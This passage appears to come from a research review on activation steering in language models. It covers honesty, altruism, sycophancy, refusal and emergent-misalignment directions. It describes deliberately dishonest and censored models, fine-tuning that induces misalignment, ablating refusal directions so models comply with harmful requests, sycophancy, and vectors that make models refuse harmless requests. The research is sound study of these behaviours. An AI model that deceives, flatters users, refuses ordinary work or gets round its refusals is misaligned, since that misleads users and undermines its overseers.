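Several earlier studies had found honesty steering weak or harmful. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* summarises an Anthropic study of 32 deliberately dishonest models. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised their average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. Steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which plain prompts outperformed steering, and earlier work that found steering ineffective in the game Among Us.

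AuditBench produced the most negative result. Across all its models, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 22.3% when it also had an honesty-steering tool.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested honesty without using malicious prompts or added fine-tuning to induce false answers. They asked Qwen3 models about subjects that the developer had trained them to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Because the models normally answer these questions falsely, they are a good test of whether a method can raise honesty above its baseline. The most reliable methods were fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data, putting truthful examples in the prompt, and having the model continue plain text outside the chat format. Steering was less reliable. In the smaller model, fine-tuning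 raised the share of true facts revealed across ten answers from 26% to 73%.

Herbster and colleagues reply that the earlier failures came largely from poor training data for the vector and from steering at the wrong layer. They report cutting the rate of lies on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% for steering in the Anthropic study. Their results support the point about layers. Honesty peaked sharply around layer 26 of Llama's 80, whereas AuditBench had steered the same model at layer 40. Qwen responded best halfway through its 64 layers. The explanation fits the censorship study less well, because Casademunt and colleagues did try a layer halfway through their Qwen models.

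Uniform addition scored 77.1% on MASK, between the other two methods, so the selective methods can't be the main reason for the better results there. The remaining explanations are the data and the layer. The team hasn't separated their effects, because it didn't test the older vectors at its preferred layer or its own vector at the layers used for them.

Independent work supports both sides of the dispute. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven smaller models on MASK. They compared steering at a single layer with a schedule that spreads the push over many layers, giving layer $\ell$ the strength

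$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The push is strongest at layer $\mu$ and fades on either side at a rate set by $\sigma$. The results depended heavily on both the method and the model (figures are honesty scores in per cent):

| Model | Unsteered | Single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | not listed | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
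| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Single-layer steering made both of these Qwen models less honest but more than doubled Mistral's score. Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results on all of it, so the gains may be slightly inflated. However, a second group also found gains over the baseline using a different method, though a poor choice of layers can reverse them. In the two models where they compared the methods, spreading the steering across layers also beat light fine-tuning for the same honest behaviour, unlike in the Anthropic study.

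It is unclear how much of the effect comes from honesty itself. Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the prompt with unrelated chat made their models more truthful, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat data. They suggest that some successful methods work by impairing a model's ability to hide information, not by encouraging it to be honest. Steering could do the same by disrupting an instruction to lie. Herbster and colleagues report no control with random vectors on MASK, so the effect of disruption alone is unknown.

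They also don't compare steering with an honest system prompt on MASK. Their results are good evidence against the claim that steering barely affects honesty, but not against the claim that prompting works better. Steering has a clear advantage when an attacker controls the prompt or when fine-tuning has already changed the model. For an ordinary model with a trusted prompt, an honest system prompt takes less effort and may work just as well.

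## Altruism and sycophancy vectors: steering toward a trait and away from it

Most of the directions covered so far represent bad traits, so adding one made a model worse and subtracting it made the model better. The asymmetry could therefore mean either that bad behaviour is easier to produce than good behaviour, or that adding any trait is easier than removing it. Altruism can help distinguish these explanations because it is a good trait. Steering toward altruism should have the larger effect if adding is easier, while steering away from it should have the larger effect if bad behaviour is easier to produce.

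### An altruism vector in three games

Sun and Zhang (2026) ran this test on Qwen 2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*. The model answered 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charitable giving and volunteering, under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. Sun and Zhang built a contrastive vector from the two sets of answers and added it at layer 20 of 28, with strengths from −5 to 5.

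The steered model then played games about money. In the Dictator Game, it receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the proposed split, which leaves both with nothing. In the Apology Game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much compensation to pay.

Adding the vector raised the amounts in all three games. The average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to $55 at a strength of 3. In the Apology Game, a judge model's altruism ratings tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, but the payments rose by only half, so the steered model's language changed more than its decisions.

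Subtracting the vector had weaker and more variable effects. Choices became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that the offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games increased. Even as its offers rose, the model's reasoning sounded more like that of a payoff maximiser. In the Dictator Game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response at −3, compared with 0.2 times without steering.

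These results are evidence against the idea that bad behaviour is always easier to produce than good behaviour. They also show that steering can make an ordinary model more generous than its baseline, just as it raised honesty above baseline on MASK. Whether the added generosity is an improvement depends on the setting, since few people would want an agent to give away more than half of their money.

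### Why subtracting altruism did so little

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie on different directions, in which case subtracting altruism would remove generosity without adding selfishness. Their evidence is that the model's answers under self-interested instructions resembled its answers with no instruction, both in altruism ratings and in position along the vector. They point out that the model may be self-interested by default.

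On either reading, the low end of the vector is close to the model's normal behaviour, so subtracting the vector moves the model into a region the examples didn't cover. Subtracting an "evil" vector from an ordinary assistant has the same effect.

Steering away from altruism probably has a weaker effect partly because the gift can't fall below $0. If you treat the gift as a percentage, the rise from $15 to $55 is a shift of about 1.9 in log-odds, and an equal shift downward would leave a gift of about $2.50. A vector with perfectly symmetric effects in log-odds would therefore add $40 when steering toward altruism but remove only about $12.50 when steering away from it.

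Offers may have risen below −2 because strong steering pushes activations outside their normal range, where the later layers behave erratically. Neither a floor nor a separate selfishness direction explains the rise. If the altruism vector were unrelated to selfishness, subtracting more of it should have left offers unchanged. Sun and Zhang raise the possibility of out-of-range activations to explain why coherence fell at high strengths in both directions. Responses became less varied, the final choice sometimes contradicted the reasoning, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

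Erratic answers could raise the average gift by themselves. If 80% of answers under strong negative steering gave $10 and the other 20% gave arbitrary amounts averaging $50, the overall average would be $18, above the unsteered $15, even though most answers had become more selfish. The spread of individual gifts would show whether this happened. A selfish player also has a reason to offer more in the Ultimatum Game, where a low offer risks rejection, but not in the Dictator Game.

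Sun and Zhang found similar results for forgiveness. Adding a forgiveness vector raised the judge's ratings in every game. Subtracting it had little effect in some games, lowered ratings strongly in others and raised them in some versions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the ratings did not reliably reflect the model's behaviour. When the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously returned nothing, adding the vector raised the ratings and made the model talk about rebuilding confidence, but it handed over less money.

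Subtracting an altruism vector can make a model less altruistic. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a vector from the Dictator Game and tests it in several other games. In the Trust Game, an investor chooses how much money to hand to a second player, who may return some of it. The unsteered model invested 16.4% of its money. Steering at a strength of 1 raised this to 43.2%, and steering at −1 lowered it to 2.8%. Adding the vector had about twice the effect of subtracting it in percentage points, but subtracting it had the larger effect in log-odds (about 1.9, compared with 1.4).

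That model started out about as ungenerous as Sun and Zhang's, so subtraction can work even from a low starting point. Weak subtraction therefore isn't a fixed property of altruism. It may depend on the source of the vector, since one came from a game about sharing money and the other from general moral dilemmas. The strength may also matter, because −1 in one experiment isn't comparable with −3 in the other.

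### Less sycophancy, or less agreement?

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a bad trait that ordinary models already show quite often, so an experimenter can try to reduce it without first misaligning the model.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, while looking for ways to keep conversations between models from becoming repetitive. They built a contrastive vector from answers that match and answers that contradict the user's stated opinion in 2,000 survey questions. On 300 further questions, they measured the average difference in log-probability between the matching and contradicting answers, where zero would mean no preference for either.

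The unsteered model scored 1.529. Steering at −10 lowered the score to 0.632, and steering at −20 lowered it to 0.244, so the second ten units reduced the score by less than half as much as the first ten. If the two answers were the only options, the model would choose the user's side about 82%, 65% and 56% of the time at these three scores.

The model still leaned toward the user at −20, yet at −10 it had already begun to resist plain truths. When Kong and colleagues asked whether it agreed that 2+2=4, it began its answer with "No", then called the sum a mathematical fact not open to disagreement. They call this "forced contrarianism". Some of the change was welcome, since the steered model declined when a user asked it to take their side in an argument without hearing from the friend involved. Steering toward sycophancy also had a limit. At +20, the model agreed about the sum and then repeated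 the word "arithmetic" over and over.

These are single examples, but *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measures the same over-correction by presenting each claim both with a user who supports it and with a user who opposes it. On evenly balanced questions of opinion, steering against sycophancy reduced agreement by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. That is mostly an improvement, since a model that agrees with both sides is flattering at least one of them. On well-established facts, the model almost never agreed with false claims even without steering, so there was little to correct. But its agreement with true claims, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%.

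Over-correction is unsurprising given how Kong and colleagues built their vector. All of their examples contrast agreeing and disagreeing with a stated opinion, and none distinguishes agreeing because the user is right from agreeing because the user wants agreement. The opposite direction therefore represents disagreement, which is only sometimes honest.

Choosing examples more carefully helps. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses separate vectors for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. Steering along the sycophantic vector changed how often the model endorsed false claims but barely changed how often it agreed with true ones. The answer format also matters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), 200 of the 300 test questions offered the options "Agree" and "Disagree", so a vector that only made the model say "Agree" could look like a sycophancy vector. The experimenters therefore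 repeated the test with the options reversed and separately measured the model's preference for each answer letter.

Even a well-made vector may work for only one kind of sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In a Gemma model, the vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either could move the sycophancy rate almost linearly between 63% and 82%. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.

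### Adding a skeptic instead

If subtracting sycophancy makes a model contrarian, adding a persona with better habits might be an alternative. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, using vectors from the persona library that Lu and colleagues had released with the Assistant Axis. Each vector points from the default assistant toward a role, such as Skeptic or Judge, and was made without examples of sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues compared these vectors with a dedicated sycophancy vector on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states a view.

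Before steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen3 32B 84% of the time. The table shows the change in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer and, in brackets, the change in the sycophancy rate in percentage points.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the sycophancy vector | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Add Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
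| Add Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Add Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Add a random vector (average of ten) | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

On average, steering toward the three critical roles reduced the log-odds 68% as much as the dedicated vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The role directions were nearly unrelated to the dedicated vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Adding a suitable persona can therefore have similar results to subtracting a bad trait, even when the two interventions are quite different.

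The evidence from Gemma is more convincing than the evidence from Qwen, where random vectors also lowered sycophancy. The random vectors' effects varied so much that the critical roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Subtracting a Contrarian vector reduced Qwen's sycophancy by 2.27, as much as adding the Devil's Advocate did, which would be unlikely if the roles' meanings explained the results. Qwen began with a strong preference for the user's side, and almost any disturbance that makes answers more arbitrary will weaken a strong preference. The same process could have raised the stingy model's gifts in the Dictator Game.

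Kelkar and colleagues also tried to increase sycophancy by adding vectors for three agreeable roles: Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. In Gemma, which had plenty of room for an increase, sycophancy rose by an average of only 0.03. Qwen had less room because it started at 84%, and the Pacifist vector made its answers collapse into repetitive loops. This isn't a clean test of symmetry, because the agreeable vectors aren't the critical vectors reversed, and a peacekeeper isn't necessarily sycophantic. In Gemma, the Judge vector was more similar to Peacekeeper than to either of the other critical roles.

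Other vectors can increase sycophancy, but the effects in two papers are small. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, steering Qwen3-30B with the sycophantic-agreement vector made it give in to the user about a quarter of a turn earlier in longer conversations. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering along an axis of emotional arousal raised sycophancy on another set of philosophy questions from 69% to 71% in one direction and lowered it to 65% in the other.

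To check for over-correction, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims. With the Skeptic, the Judge or the dedicated vector, the correct fact appeared in all 16 answers, as it did without steering. An answer passed if it contained the correct fact, even if the model was awkward about agreeing, so this result is compatible with the finding that steered models resist true statements. The "No" about 2+2=4 would have passed, because the model went on to confirm the sum. Steering against sycophancy may therefore make a model worse at agreeing with true claims well before it damages its knowledge.

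### The best achievable change on each side

Instead of comparing the two directions at a single strength, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the largest change in each direction that didn't cost the model too much ability. Let $B(\alpha)$ be the average probability of the answer that shows a behaviour, and let $d$ be +1 for steering toward the behaviour and −1 for steering away. The chosen strength is

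$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; d\,\big[B(\alpha)-B(0)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon.$$

Here $C(\alpha)$ is the worst change in accuracy on three general ability tests, taken at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval, and $\varepsilon$ is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj calls the resulting trade-off a behaviour–capability frontier.

The experiment covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. With a budget of 1 point, the best permitted strength was zero in 32 of them. With a budget of 3 points, 55 allowed some steering, and 40 of those met the requirements for both behaviour and ability on new questions. The budget limits losses only on the tests it includes, and at the 3-point settings, accuracy on a separate set of maths problems fell by about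 10 points on average.

The next table gives changes in percentage points on two-choice questions at the 3-point settings. Each cell shows the change from steering away from the trait, then the change from steering toward it. A positive number means the model moved in the intended direction.

| Model | Sycophancy, language research | Sycophancy, politics | Hallucination, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
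| Llama 2 7B | 13.2 / −1.2 | 3.8 / 3.0 | 9.2 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 / 2.3 | 3.2 / 1.0 | 4.2 / 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 / 1.7 | −1.7 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.6 / 0.9 | 5.8 / 1.7 | −1.8 / 3.7 |

For sycophancy, steering away worked better in seven of the eight comparisons, with an average change of 7.3 points, compared with 1.2 for steering toward it. For hallucination, which here means inventing information or accepting a false premise, the averages were nearly equal at 4.2 and 4.6 points. The sycophancy results are a clear exception to an earlier observation by Chen and colleagues, which Sun and Zhang cite, that steering toward a trait generally works better than steering away from it.

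Ordinary models already often favour the user's side, so a ceiling effect probably explains part of the gap in sycophancy. Raj's open-ended test better shows how much room there was for sycophancy to increase. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored written answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour, without being told which came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
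|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering away from sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score by 0.94, and steering toward it raised the score by 0.48. The decrease covered 41% of the distance to the bottom of the scale and the increase covered 28% of the distance to the top, so the room available in each direction explains only some of the difference. In Raj's experiments, subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it didn't increase refusal.

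Hallucination increased in both directions, as callousness did when Berg and Lulla steered along their dark-triad latents. The same vectors had worked about equally well both ways on TruthfulQA, but choosing between two given answers hides much of the damage from steering because the model can't ramble or make up a third answer. The small differences for refusal and hallucination are uncertain, since there were only 24 prompts per behaviour and the judge was not checked against human raters. Still, there is no sign that subtracting the hallucination vector made the models' writing more accurate.

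The altruism and sycophancy results suggest that the model's starting point matters more than whether the trait is good or bad, or whether it is added or subtracted. Adding the vector worked best for altruism, where the stingy model had more room to become generous, and subtracting it worked best for sycophancy, where the sycophantic models had more room to become independent. The range of activations that a model normally produces probably matters too. Izawa and colleagues, who built their vectors by contrasting a trait with neutral answers, link the early loss of coherence under amplification to behaviour outside the model's usual distribution. Suppressing a trait at first only moves the model back toward neutral answers, and coherence suffers once the suppression goes too far.

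### A reversal that is nearly symmetric

If symmetry depends on having room to move in both directions, the effects should look most symmetric for a behaviour that starts near the middle of its scale. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six open-weight models with vectors for nine behaviours, none of them designed to control refusal, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests. Some vectors raised compliance and others lowered it. When the sign was reversed, they found an "approximately symmetric reversal" of these effects.

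The starting compliance rate is plausibly part of the explanation, because it limits how far compliance can rise or fall. Li and colleagues report a largest increase of 57 points and a largest decrease of 50, and compliance can fall by 50 points only if it starts at 50% or more. Effects were much larger when the requests came with simple jailbreaks, which can raise compliance from near zero. The symmetry must be only approximate in the larger Qwen models, which started with lower compliance than the smaller ones but changed more.

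The vectors' relation to refusal is another part. Those pointing away from a model's refusal direction tended to raise compliance, and those pointing toward it tended to lower it. Under one type of jailbreak, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. However, the measure behind that figure can't detect asymmetry. With $R(\alpha)$ as the compliance rate, it is

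$$\text{slope} = \frac{R(1.5)-R(-1.5)}{3}.$$

A vector that raises compliance by 30 points in one direction and changes nothing in the other has the same slope as a vector that raises it by 15 points in one direction and lowers it by 15 in the other. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the average effect by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so overlap with that direction predicts the effect well but causes only part of it.

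Refusing and complying are also normal behaviours for a chat model, unlike extreme malice or generosity, so a moderate push either way may keep the activations within their usual range. Lower compliance isn't always better. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed toward refusal also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, much as subtracting sycophancy made models less likely to agree with true statements.

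## Which picture of internal alignment fits the cases

Steering away from misalignment usually repairs a misaligned model but seldom improves one that is already aligned. At least four accounts of how a model represents alignment could explain this, and they make different predictions for the four basic steering experiments.

### Four accounts and their predictions

The simplest account has a single axis, $u$, that runs from bad behaviour to good. Let $L_i$ be the log-odds of some good behaviour $i$, such as telling the truth. The account assumes that

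$$L_i = b_i + k_i\,(h\cdot u),$$

where $b_i$ is a constant and $k_i$ is a positive sensitivity. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes $L_i$ by $\alpha k_i(v\cdot u)$, so a direction matters only through its overlap with $u$. All good behaviours should improve or decline together, and a direction that is good at causing misalignment should be equally good at repairing it. Steering an aligned model toward the good end should work too, and experiments miss the improvement only because their tests have ceilings.

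Another possibility is that bad personas and protective assistant features are separate, and that neither kind of feature can fall below zero. Dupré la Tour's distinction between drivers and protective features in GPT-4o is of this type. One formula that behaves this way is

$$L_{\text{bad}} = b + \max(0,\; d - p),$$

where $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the log-odds of a malicious answer, $d$ is the drive from bad personas and $p$ is the protection. Suppose a normal model has $d=0$ and $p=2$, and bad training raises $d$ to 5. The log-odds of malice rise by 3. Subtracting 3 from $d$ or adding 3 to $p$ restores the original value, and going further achieves nothing. In the normal model, $d$ can't fall and raising $p$ has no effect. Even removing all the protection changes nothing, because there is no malice for it to hold back. Protective features can therefore repair a misaligned model without being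 able to misalign a normal one.

Work on the Assistant Axis suggested the edge account, which concerns how far a model can move rather than how many directions there are. It assumes that the default assistant lies near the edge of the personas the model learned, and that later layers process activations beyond that edge poorly. Adding a bad direction should therefore leave the text coherent, while subtracting it should bring a misaligned model back to the edge but not much further.

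Finally, "good" may be several traits, each with its own direction $u_i$ instead of a shared $u$. A model could score near the top of the scale for compassion and still lie fairly often, so each trait would have its own room to improve. Adding one trait's direction should improve that trait and affect the others only to the extent that their directions overlap with it.

| Experiment | Single axis | Separate features | Edge | Several traits |
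|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bad direction to an aligned model | Worse on every measure | Malicious once the push exceeds the protection | Worse, in coherent text | Worse on the traits involved |
| Subtract it from a misaligned model | Recovers on every measure | Recovers if that persona is active | Recovers as far as the normal assistant | Recovers on the traits involved |
| Subtract it from an aligned model | Better wherever the test has headroom | No change | Little gain, then damaged text | Better only if the model normally shows that bad trait |
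| Add a good direction to an aligned model | All good traits improve together | No change from protective features | Little gain, then damaged text | That trait improves, if it has headroom |

### How the cases compare

In the next table, a case fits an account if the result matches what the account predicts. "Cannot tell" means that the account predicts nothing definite, or that the test could not have shown the predicted result.

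| Case | Single axis | Separate features | Edge | Several traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, jailbreak and insecure-code directions make ordinary models misbehave | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| GPT-4o's assistant latents repair misaligned copies but barely misalign the original | Cannot tell | Fits | Fits | Cannot tell |
| Subtracting some suppressed latents misaligns Llama | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Cannot tell |
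| Two Gemma 2 latents cause equal misalignment but repair it unequally | Conflicts | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Subtracting dark-trait latents makes an ordinary Llama more callous | Conflicts | Cannot tell | Fits | Cannot tell |
| Under a jailbreak, steering toward the assistant has more effect than steering away | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits | Cannot tell |
| Honesty steering makes ordinary models lie less on MASK | Fits | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits |
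| A misaligned Llama becomes more honest than the original but stays misaligned | Conflicts | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits |
| An altruism vector makes an ordinary Qwen much more generous | Fits | Cannot tell | Conflicts | Fits |
| Subtracting sycophancy first helps, then makes models contrarian | Conflicts | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits |

The clearest evidence against a single axis comes from a Llama model that Herbster and colleagues steered after it had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Steering made it more honest than the original model. If one axis governed both honesty and general alignment, the steered model would be further toward the good end than the original and should be no more misaligned, but about a quarter of its answers were still misaligned. This argument assumes only that both measures improve as the model moves toward the good end, and doesn't depend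 on log-odds or any particular curve. Fine-tuning could have changed how the later layers respond to the axis, shifting one $b_i$ more than another, but an axis that needs a separate correction for each behaviour explains much less.

The Gemma 2 latents that Vetter and colleagues tested provide similar evidence about repair. If misalignment lies along a single axis $u$, a latent's overlap with $u$ determines its effect in both directions, so two latents that induce misalignment equally well should repair it equally well at comparable strengths. But the megalomania latent repaired misalignment several times better than the gender latent did.

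The altruism result conflicts with the edge account only if the account covers every good trait. Supporters could limit the account to the Assistant Axis and accept that the model could still become much more generous. The MASK result is less informative, because the pressure to lie may already have moved the model away from its usual position.

The several-traits account conflicts with nothing in the table, but it rules out very little because it allows each trait to have any starting level and any amount of overlap with the others. To test it properly, an experimenter would need to measure those overlaps first and then predict which traits move together.

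### Separate directions for alignment and misalignment

Measurements of the directions themselves also support the picture of separate features. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt built two axes for Qwen2.5-32B. The "alignment axis" was the chat model's average activation minus the base model's, and the persona axis was a contrastive vector for misaligned responses. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.06 in absolute value.

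They then fine-tuned four copies of the chat model on either insecure or secure code, either updating all the weights or training a small set of added weights (LoRA). All four copies moved back toward the base model to a similar degree, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80 between their shift and the alignment axis. But only the copy trained on insecure code with LoRA moved toward the misaligned persona. It was also the only copy that became noticeably misaligned, with 3.4% of its answers misaligned.

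So a model can lose part of what chat training added without becoming malicious, as the separate-features account predicts. But the alignment axis doesn't measure only goodness, because chat training also changes style and format. Finding two perpendicular axes also doesn't rule out a third that runs from bad to good.

Misalignment directions also differ from one another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the data seems to explain part of the difference. In a Qwen model, rewriting the bad medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

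The differences also affected behaviour. When Li and colleagues took the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and ablated its own misalignment direction, misalignment fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. Ablating the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%. If both directions were estimates of the same good-bad axis, ablating either should have reduced misalignment. The medical model's activations may have had a negative component along the insecure-code direction, so setting it to zero moved them toward the other model's bad behaviour. The result comes from a single model, so how often this happens is unknown.

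They also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. In four models trained on insecure code, answers were less evil when the question's activations were further from those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the original models were given a system prompt to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. In Olmo, however, the two correlations were nearly identical, at −0.65 and −0.66.

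Zhang and colleagues similarly used activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would later draw harmful answers, and their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. These findings count against the idea that a single villainous persona takes over the whole model. They are compatible with a version of the separate-features account in which training strengthens several narrower personas, each tied to particular kinds of question.

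### Side effects with opposite signs

A much wider survey of steering shows why a single axis can't cover behaviour in general. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as concision, empathy and refusal, in three open-weight models. They built a contrastive vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably increased the behaviour they were built for. They steered with each of these vectors at five strengths, and a separate model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. The effect $M_{ij}$ is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score against the strength of vector $i$.

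Each vector significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. Among pairs of behaviours where steering toward each one significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. This compares the effects of two different vectors, so it is not an asymmetry between $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ along one vector.

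If a single axis explains the steering effects, $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ should never have opposite signs. On that account, steering with vector $i$ changes behaviour $j$ by $M_{ij}=k_j(v_i\cdot u)$, where $k_j$ may now be negative for behaviours that decrease along the axis. Each vector increases its own behaviour, so $k_i(v_i\cdot u)$ is positive and $v_i\cdot u$ has the same sign as $k_i$. Both $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ therefore have the sign of $k_ik_j$.

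They can occur if the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction that later layers use to detect it. Take two behaviours, A and B, in a two-dimensional activation space:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

A steering vector's effect on a behaviour is the vector's dot product with that behaviour's readout. Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. Steering toward A also raises B by 1, but steering toward B lowers A by 1. The two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0 and can't be used to predict either of these cross-effects.

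A measure of similarity between two vectors gives the same value whichever vector comes first, so it cannot predict effects that change sign when the order is reversed. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They did better by estimating how later layers transform a steering vector and using a separate readout for each behaviour. Among the tenth of effects that this method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

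The study doesn't rule out a narrower axis that governs only moral behaviour, since most of the 67 behaviours concern things like coding help, tutoring and creative writing. One dominant pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, but it ran from terse answers to elaborate ones. The results also complicate the several-traits account, because steering toward honesty may well change many other traits, and not necessarily in the way that the similarity of their vectors suggests.

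One result gives more support to symmetry. The effects of steering were close to a straight line across the positive and negative strengths that kept the text fluent. A straight line failed a statistical test in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but a curve typically explained only 6 to 8 percentage points more of the variation. For many ordinary behaviours, then, small opposite pushes have roughly opposite effects. The separate-features account predicts a sharp bend near zero for misaligned personas, but few of the 67 behaviours involve malice, so this result is only a weak test of that prediction.

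### Many refusal directions, one apparent effect

Later results complicate the idea that refusal has a single direction, though refusal looked for some time like the best example of a behaviour that does. *Minionese* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which found that ablating one direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. It also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones of directions that could control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from one for refusing it. Zhao and colleagues also showed that a jailbroken model may still recognise the harm while no longer refusing.

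*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, explaining that an AI has no body, and asking for missing information. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. The main difference was in how the model refused. Some directions produced moral objections, and others produced statements about what an AI can't do or short expressions of confusion. Because nearly every answer was a refusal, the test could have missed differences in the directions' strength, which weakens what looks like good evidence for a single refusal axis.

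Ablation gave different results. On a mixed set of harmful requests that the models normally refused, ablating any one direction stopped at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in a Llama model, but up to 74% in a Qwen model. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

Some simple geometry can explain why one direction is enough to cause refusal but not to remove it. Suppose each refusal direction is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a specific part $w_i$, of equal size and perpendicular to everything else:

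$$v_i = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,w_i.$$

Any two of these directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in the typical measurements. Adding any $v_i$ pushes the model along $s$, so a large enough push always causes refusal. But ablating a single $v_i$ removes only half of an activation's component along $s$, which may leave enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the parts specific to each one, so ablating the average removes about 92% of the component along $s$.

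Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found the same kind of structure, in which types of refusal share a core of latents and many other latents are tied to a particular style or subject. Misalignment may be similar. Adding any of several bad directions could make an aligned model malicious by pushing on a shared component, but subtracting them from a misaligned model could repair it to different degrees because each removes a different part of the problem. An experiment that only adds directions would make such a model appear to have a single axis of misalignment.

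### Why steering is weak evidence about representation

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations whether or not the model would ever produce that direction itself. A successful experiment shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but not that it normally determines the model's behavior.

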